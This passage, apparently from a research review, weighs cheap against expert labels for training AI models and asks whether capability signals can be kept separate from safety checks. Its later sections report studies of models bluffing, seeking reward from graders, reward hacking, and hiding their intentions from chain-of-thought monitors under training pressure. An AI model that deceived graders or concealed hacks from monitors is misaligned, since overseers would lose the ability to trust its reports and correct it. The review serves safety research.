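In all these experiments, the researchers had correct labels and could see that a method had found political leaning or toxicity. But developers most want label-free methods for tasks that have no correct labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting when an AI system breaks the law in ways people would not notice. A method that had found the wrong concept would still produce consistent, confident labels, and nothing would look wrong until the method failed badly.

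The experiments gave the methods help that a developer would not have. A probe does not show which of its two groups is the true one, so Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to decide. They also chose which layer of the network to read based on how well CCS did on ordinary GSM8K problems.

In their summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues say that ICM still needs human input. People have to state the concept they want and, the paper adds, check that the model interprets it as they intended.

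Sometimes this check needs only a few reliable labels. A method that labels LIAR statements by political leaning is right about the facts only about half the time, so ten reliable labels would usually be enough to detect the problem. Its chance of getting at least nine out of ten randomly chosen statements right is about 1%.

A concept that matches the truth wherever people can check is harder to distinguish from it. For example, a model may represent both what is true and what educated people believe. These give the same label on any question that experts answer correctly, so no number of correct expert labels can show which one the method has found. They differ only where the experts are wrong, and there the experts' labels would be evidence for the wrong concept.

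## Dividing a labelling budget between cheap and expensive judgements

Most of the experiments so far fix label quality in advance. A developer with a labelling budget can choose it, for instance by buying 1,000 labels from a small model or 100 from an expert. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts the price of a human label at $0.50 to $1.00 and a language model's label at $0.001 to $0.01. Experts in difficult subjects cost far more.

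### Three regimes

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice with pretrained language models. They turned standard language tests into yes/no questions. The weak labels came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and the good ones from the tests' answer keys. The price was set at 1 notional unit for a good label and 0.1 for a weak one. They then trained the student, Llama-3 8B, on the weak labels first and the good ones second.

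These are the best results at four budgets, averaged over three tests. The label counts are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded shares.

| Budget in units | Best share of weak labels | What this buys | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | All | 650 weak | 70% |
| 257 | Nine tenths | 1,220 weak, 135 good | 77% |
| 1,025 | Three tenths | 420 weak, 980 good | 82% |
| 4,097 | None | 4,097 good | 87% |

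Mallen and Belrose call the smallest budgets quantity-dominant, because every unit is best spent on weak labels. In the mixed regime, a combination of weak and good labels does better than either kind alone. In the quality-dominant regime, the developer should buy only good labels. The table gives shares of labels, not of money. Weak labels take about half the budget at 257 units but only about 4% at 1,025 units, so the larger budget is already close to quality-dominant.

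In another set of runs, weak labels cost half a unit and the best result at 257 units was 63%. Using 257 good labels alone therefore scored at most 63%, at least 14 points below the mix with cheaper weak labels. At 1,025 units, good labels alone reached 80%, only 2 points below the best mix, a gap within the variation between runs.

The budgets exclude the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the weak labeller, nearly twice as many as the largest budget in the table could buy. The results therefore apply most directly to a developer who already has a cheap labeller.

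### Why the best mix moves

Suppose one correct yes/no label costs the same as ten labels that are each right 70% of the time. Together, the ten weak labels carry up to 1.2 bits of information, slightly more than the one bit in the correct label. They can therefore be the better purchase while the student model is still learning what the task is.

A small model tends to get the same kinds of question wrong, so once the student has learned most of what the small model's weak labels can teach, extra labels mostly repeat its mistakes. A good label is then worth more than ten weak ones because it can correct those mistakes. With a still larger budget, the developer can afford enough good labels to train the student fully, and the weak ones add nothing.

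Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, derive a similar rule for a statistical problem. A researcher has free labels from two AI models and wants to estimate some quantity, such as how strongly hedging is related to politeness in online requests. For 1 unit, a person will say which of the two AI labels is closer to the truth. For ρ units, the person will supply the true label:

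ρ × (number of true labels) + (number of comparisons) ≤ budget

Dong and colleagues prove that the researcher must buy some true labels, because without them the estimate can stay wrong however much data there is. Comparisons are worth buying only if the information they add justifies their price. The result is about estimating a quantity, not training a model, but it is still a reason not to rely entirely on cheap judgements.

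### Larger models and better-chosen questions

Larger students needed fewer good labels. Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Training on 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but it brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with just 10 good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so weak labels were not worth buying at any budget. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-4o-mini, which may have made its knowledge unusually easy to elicit.

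This complicates the prediction that label quality matters less as models get stronger. A stronger model may learn more from weak labels, but it may also need so few good labels that there is little reason to economise on them.

Mallen and Belrose also tested uncertainty sampling. After training on the weak labels, the student gives each remaining question a probability of "yes", and the developer buys good labels for the questions closest to 50%. With a budget of 257 units, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. It made no difference at 1,025 or 4,097 units, probably because the developer was buying so many good labels that it mattered less which questions got them. The method also delays training, since people can't start the expensive labelling until the student has trained on the weak labels.

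Putting two labelled examples in each prompt helped at more budgets, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at 65 units and from 82% to 84% at 1,025. The examples could have weak labels, since the accuracy of the labels hardly mattered. The examples seem to have shown the student what the task was, as in other experiments on prompting.

### When the expensive labels are no better

In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, the expensive labels were correct by definition. Human preference labels can be wrong, and Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found in *Human or Synthetic?* that they can also be poor value for money. The researchers estimated that a human-labelled pair of responses costs $1.30, while a pair written and judged by language models costs about $0.01 for general helpfulness and $0.02 for summarising. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data.

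The gains from synthetic data came mostly from the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. $1,000 bought only 769 human pairs, which usually brought little improvement. At $13,000, human data overtook synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summarising.

Mixing did not help either. On a $13,000 budget, Llama-3.1-8B's summaries beat the reference summaries 52% to 56% of the time after training on a mix, compared with 59% after training on human data alone and 72% on synthetic data alone. This does not necessarily contradict the mixed regime, because Banerjee and colleagues trained on both kinds of data in a single run, whereas Mallen and Belrose trained on the good labels last. Banerjee and colleagues also tried only mixes that spent at least 95% of the money on human data. On summarising, the human data was worse than the synthetic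 data, so there was no reason to expect it to correct the synthetic data's faults.

A language model judged these comparisons. It agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, though this was measured on only 50 comparisons per task.

Human data also varied widely in quality. One collection inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, which reward jokes and early posting as well as helpfulness. Training on it left all three models worse than they started. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs barely improved the reward models. After people and models had checked and filtered the data, 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Checking labels can therefore be a better use of a labelling budget than collecting more of them.

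### Choosing which weak labels to use

A developer can also get more from weak labels by using only some of them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses a weak label only where the strong model probably can't answer reliably. The strong model answers questions from a dataset with an answer key, and is then trained to predict which of its answers are right. On a new task, the method keeps the strong model's answer if the predicted chance that it is right is above 80%. Otherwise, it uses the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

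With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, this beat training on every weak label:

| Test | Teacher | Student, all weak labels | Student, selective | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The method's weak point is predicting which questions the model can answer. After training on school science questions, the model ranked a SciQ question it could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time. On GSM8K mathematics problems, it ranked such pairs correctly only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. A developer who used the method on those problems would be choosing which weak labels to replace almost at random.

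In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the teacher model's internal activity whether each of its labels is right, and keep only the labels with the highest scores. On general knowledge questions, a 1-billion-parameter teacher was right 43.1% of the time. Its 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 80.9% after training on the selected ones. Training on the same number of correct labels gave 81.2%.

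The same pair of models did much worse on chess puzzles, where training on the selected labels gave 41.5% and training on correct ones gave 54.5%. The selection also favoured easier puzzles, so it may leave out the cases where a student model most needs supervision. Like Lang and colleagues' method, it needs a related dataset with correct labels, and it worked less well when the new task took a different form.

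Weak labels can also count for more or less instead of being kept or dropped. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on 30% of a set of human preferences, had it label the rest, and weighted each label by its confidence:

weight = 2 × (probability that the chosen response is better − 0.5)

A choice made with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.8, and one made with 55% confidence gets 0.1. Larger models trained this way did better than models trained on the human labels. However, another reward model scored them, and each result comes from a single run.

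These methods give less weight to cases where the weak labeller is unsure, while uncertainty sampling selects cases where the student is unsure. The two approaches are compatible, because an uncertain case is a poor choice for a cheap label but is often worth paying an expert to label.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Routing combines the two ideas by having a model label everything and people relabel the cases it probably got wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better response in each of many pairs, then trained a reward model on its choices. GPT-4o's choice was more likely to be wrong when the reward model scored it below the other response or only slightly above. They replaced some of these doubtful labels with human ones, retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

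On HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a set of summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label on HH-RLHF added 15.9 times as much accuracy as a label on a randomly chosen pair. Without human labels, five rounds of retraining raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, so the larger gains depended on people's judgements.

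Chat models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than models trained only on human labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that their process filtered out some of the noise in the human data. But they measured label accuracy by agreement with that same data, so the accuracy figures can't show whether the resulting labels were better than the human ones.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on the error rate. Its system sends the easiest questions to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to a person. To set the two cut-offs, it compares the models' answers with human answers on a sample of questions and estimates the error rate for each possible pair, with a margin for chance. It then picks the cheapest pair that stays within the limit. On MATH-500, this cost 78.51% less than using people for every question and kept the error rate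 below 5%.

Routing without such a check is risky, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested a cheap commercial model that gives a confidence score with each label. On the median task, it was at least 90% confident about 38% of the items and right about 82% of those. When it rated empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, it was right about only 38% of the items on which it was that confident, and routing would have kept those labels. Always giving the most common label would have scored 37%. On other tasks routing worked well, and passing the uncertain items to a stronger language model matched that model's accuracy at a quarter to half of its cost.

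Human annotators can be unreliable too. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, cites evidence that annotators who see a model's suggested label tend to defer to it and work no faster. Hiding the suggestion would keep their judgement independent.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Nearly all these experiments used tasks with known answers, but a developer facing a new task would have to buy reliable labels just to compare the options. Mallen and Belrose tested only yes/no classification, and they note that writing long answers or learning by RL may bring other difficulties. Their tests also contained too many errors to show what it takes to exceed 99% accuracy, where good labels might matter more because they give the right answer in unusual cases.

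The larger problem is that the budget is spent on improving average accuracy, which counts every error equally. Suppose a model labels 10,000 computer commands as safe or unsafe, and one of them would delete a company's records. Missing that command lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, the same as wrongly flagging a harmless one. Zeng and colleagues' 5% limit would allow 500 errors, and missing that command could be one of them.

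A developer could give serious errors more weight, but would first have to find some. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 500 has about a 95% chance of containing none. Uncertainty sampling will select such a case only if the model's confidence on it is low. The developer may therefore have to set aside some human effort to search for dangerous cases, even if the same effort would raise average accuracy more elsewhere.

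## Whether capability signals can be separated from safety checks

A developer could use answer keys, unit tests and weak models' labels to bring out a model's abilities, and save expert judgement for finding serious failures. The argument for this is that such feedback is often enough to elicit a skill but rarely enough to rule out uncommon harms, so an hour of expert time does more good in a safety check than in labelling training data.

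The proposal assumes that training on coarse or noisy feedback changes what a model can do without making it less honest or harder to check. Most of the evidence against the proposal concerns that assumption.

### The case for dividing the work

Parts of the argument appear in writing on scalable oversight, the search for ways to judge the actions of even very capable AI systems. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the main difficulty is usually the time this takes. People could judge almost any single action if they spent long enough on it, but a system may take far too many actions for people to judge each one this carefully.

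Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of expert time and a system that takes a million actions. Spread evenly, that time comes to 3.6 seconds per action. If a filter that needs no expert time picks out the 10,000 most suspicious actions, the experts can spend six minutes on each.

An example in the comments on Shlegeris's post shows how the work might be divided. An AI system submits a code change, and a reviewer has to rate how good the change is and decide whether it is actively harmful, for instance because it adds a security hole. Automated tests can do much of the rating, but to look for harm, the reviewer may have to read the code closely and go through the record of what the system did.

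*oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* describes a similar division in current practice, where people label behaviour during training and researchers test for unwanted behaviour afterwards. It objects that both stages rely mainly on human effort, which cannot keep up as AI systems grow. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* also expects human labour to fall short of what robust alignment needs. It suggests using human judgements as safety filters, and deploying a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI help.

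Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples in RL, the best way to train them may be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. Training would then compete with safety checks for the same experts, which would weaken the case for dividing the work. The competition might be mild, since Mallen and Belrose's strongest model needed only ten good labels, but they tested only yes/no classification.

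### The same checker in training and in use

Suppose a checker catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. J, the difference between the rates at which it accepts good and bad outputs, is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. If the checker's errors are random, that is more than enough for training. Learning would take only about 12% more steps than with a perfect checker, according to Rad and colleagues' formula.

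Now suppose the developer uses the same checker to screen a million outputs, 100 of which would cause serious harm:

| | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 |

The safety check misses ten serious harms, and fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is genuine. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

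Training averages over many judgements, so if the checker wrongly rewards one answer, thousands of other rewards can outweigh it. But a safety check has to be right about each output separately, and a false alarm on one output does not make up for a missed harm on another.

The checker still helps direct human review. Reviewing the 10,089 flagged outputs finds 90 of the harms, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. A second checker with the same error rates would catch nine of the remaining ten if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but false alarms would roughly double to 19,900. Independence is also hard to get. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

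### Traits that spread with the score

RL can change behaviour that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where outputs become more common in proportion to their reward, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

For example, suppose half of a model's outputs pass a test, and 60% of the passing outputs and 40% of the failing ones have a confident tone. The covariance between tone and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so one round of selection raises the share of confident outputs by 0.05/0.5, from 50% to 60%, even though the test doesn't measure tone. In a simulation with a very simple model, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated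 negatively. Selection could not change the frequency of a trait that no output displayed.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a related gap in automated scoring. A scorer that checks only whether an agent completed its task rewards completion in every situation, so the agent gets no feedback about when a person would have wanted it to stop.

Training a model on pass/fail marks can also leave its written reasoning less useful to anyone checking it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only the final answer. They measured the reasoning's causal importance by cutting it off after each token and calculating how likely the model already was to give its eventual answer. If that answer was just as likely near the start, the rest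 of the reasoning had little influence on it. They measured sufficiency by removing the answer from the reasoning and testing whether another model reached the same conclusion with and without seeing the question.

Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had gained more than 50 points. On one matrix task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A reader would have learned very little from that plan about how the model reached its answer.

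Yu and colleagues' explanation is fairly benign. The model probably never needed to reason on the tasks where both measures ended up low, since training it to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. They found that a small amount of SFT on good reasoning before RL raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy, but a measure that is part of the reward is no longer an independent safety check.

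### When a reward makes bluffing pay

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a more direct conflict between reward and honesty in *Honesty Is a Race*. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the answer. No test can fully confirm the answer "correct", so a simple scheme rewards that answer whenever the tests find no bug. They call it a bluff when the model answers "correct" about a buggy program.

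If the unconfirmed answer pays b, a confirmed bug pays r, and the model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed with probability p, honesty should survive when

p × r / b > 1

One of their code models had a p of 0.735 before RL. If a confirmed answer and a bluff both get a reward of 1, an honest attempt gets 0.735 on average, so training favours bluffing. To reverse this, the reward for a confirmed answer must be more than 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

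They tested the rule on code, on school mathematics with "I don't know" as the unconfirmed answer, and on small logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they define as giving honest answers in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. Runs with a ratio below 1 usually collapsed unless the model improved at honest attempts quickly enough. In a control, honest attempts were rewarded at random at the model's starting success rate, so improving did not increase the reward, and every run below the threshold collapsed.

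Rewarding the honest answer much more taught the two code models to report bugs that weren't there. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. At a ratio of 2, they judged correct programs about as well as before training.

A better remedy was to start with a generous reward and reduce it once the model had improved. On the harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a final ratio of 0.92. When training used that ratio from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 steps. When a checker could confirm both possible answers, Bottman and Oblomkov avoided the problem by rewarding only confirmed answers, and honesty stayed at 90% or more.

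These models were small and were deliberately rewarded for unconfirmed answers. But the reward is an ordinary one, and a model trained on it could score well and still be a poor choice for reviewing other systems' code. The model may still have the knowledge needed to catch the bluffs. On the easier logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before RL could still identify the truth after the model's honesty had collapsed.

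### Models that side with their grader

The most serious side effect for the proposal would be a model that learns to do whatever it expects a grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. They measured it with two copies of the same model. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents stating that its grader rewards one style of Python code while the developer prefers another, and trained the second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. If the first copy writes the first style 80% of the time and the second copy writes it 30% of the time, then

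grader gap = 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. The two preferences need to conflict because a model told only about the grader might adopt its preferred style on the assumption that users want it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap grew over the run, but it stayed small when the documents set the developer against users or a fictional law. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

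To check the measure, they applied it to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that other researchers had trained to reward hack. The trained model's average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model showed a much smaller increase, consistent with its trainers' view that it had learned the behavior less strongly.

If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, a high score on a safety test is weak evidence of what it will do when nobody is grading. The capability signal would then have made the safety check less reliable, even though the developer kept the two separate.

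*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy model, that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates. With 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps on only one kind is reinforced by about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 kinds, it is reinforced by about 10, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could benefit from all 10,000 in both cases. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments.

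There is still little evidence from real training runs. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so both results can be right, but the Olmo result shows that training on checkable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

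RL can also make good traits generalize. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) partly reproduced an OpenAI study in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved scores on separate alignment tests. The improvements were clear on one 20-billion-parameter model and much weaker on others. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes steering models towards a relatively harmless kind of reward-seeking, in case flawed RL produces some kind anyway. Both approaches try to shape a model's motives during training rather than assume that capability training can leave them unchanged.

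### Penalising what a check finds

A developer with a working safety check will be tempted to add it to the reward, penalising the model for whatever the check finds. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) examined this using a weaker model to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. This monitor could detect reward hacking far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Adding it to the reward improved behaviour when training pushed only lightly against it, but with more pressure models learned to hide their intentions.

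Google describes a more recent case in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The company analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty had affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, these were the changes over the run:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
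| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged the run by the wording of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

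In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in disclosure. The quoted passage gives no figure for how often the model hacked in that run, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also affected the hacking.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that developers should train only on the final output and never on the methods they use to detect misbehaviour. Developers can break this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of current models, because bad behaviour may go unseen or look unintentional. It adds that Anthropic does not currently rely much on written reasoning in its case for safety, which limits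 the damage.

A strict ban on acting on detected hacks leaves the model free to learn them. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead confine what the model learns from hacks a monitor detects to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The remaining model learned the intended task, and the deletion could also prevent hacks that the monitor had missed. So far they have tested this only on small models with simple monitors.

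### Harms that are rare or hard to define

A safety check needs a clear target even if it is never used in training. Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods can pick out a more prominent concept than the intended one, and that they do poorly when nearly all the examples are safe. Methods that bring out mathematical ability with little supervision may therefore fail to bring out a model's knowledge of what is dangerous.

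One answer is to create the missing cases. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour that the researchers had planted. They first tried two simple rewards, a score for how concerning the findings were and a pass/fail mark based on the planted behaviour. Both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

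Rosu and Wang then got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also found that the training cases had to include models with nothing wrong to keep false alarms low. When these models made up half of the training cases, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%.

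Training on relatively simple feedback can therefore improve a safety check as well as an ability, which makes the proposal's distinction between them less clear. But the auditor had to learn when to stay silent, and it didn't learn this from the simple rewards. Rosu and Wang also knew exactly which behaviour they had planted, and it is harder to train and score an auditor on harms that nobody has thought to plant.

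### When the separation can hold

The proposal is most plausible where a verifier can confirm everything it rewards. Checking a numerical answer against an answer key comes close to this. A claim that a program has no bugs is much harder to confirm, so the developer has to set the rewards so that an honest attempt scores higher than a bluff. The right rewards depend on how often the model succeeds, so the developer needs to recheck them as the model improves.

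The safety check also has to stay independent of training, and leaving it out of the reward is not enough to ensure that. Suppose a check catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly rejects 1% of sound ones, and a developer retrains from scratch until a model passes. If 10% of training runs produce a faulty model, about 1% of the models that pass will be faulty, but if 90% of runs do, about 48% will be. Repeated failures are therefore a reason to look for the cause in the training, because retraining alone will eventually produce a model that passes, whether or not it is sound.

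Separating safety checks from capability signals is of little use if the model behaves differently when it expects a grader. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking several times during training and after release. If this difference in behavior grew, the developer would have reason to put less trust in good scores on other safety tests.

Finally, the developer needs to know how often the check misses serious harms. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, but the developer can estimate it by planting realistic harms and counting how many the check misses. If the check catches all of 300 such cases, its miss rate on cases of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Experts would need a long time to devise 300 convincing cases, and the easily collected signals used for capability training can't replace that work.
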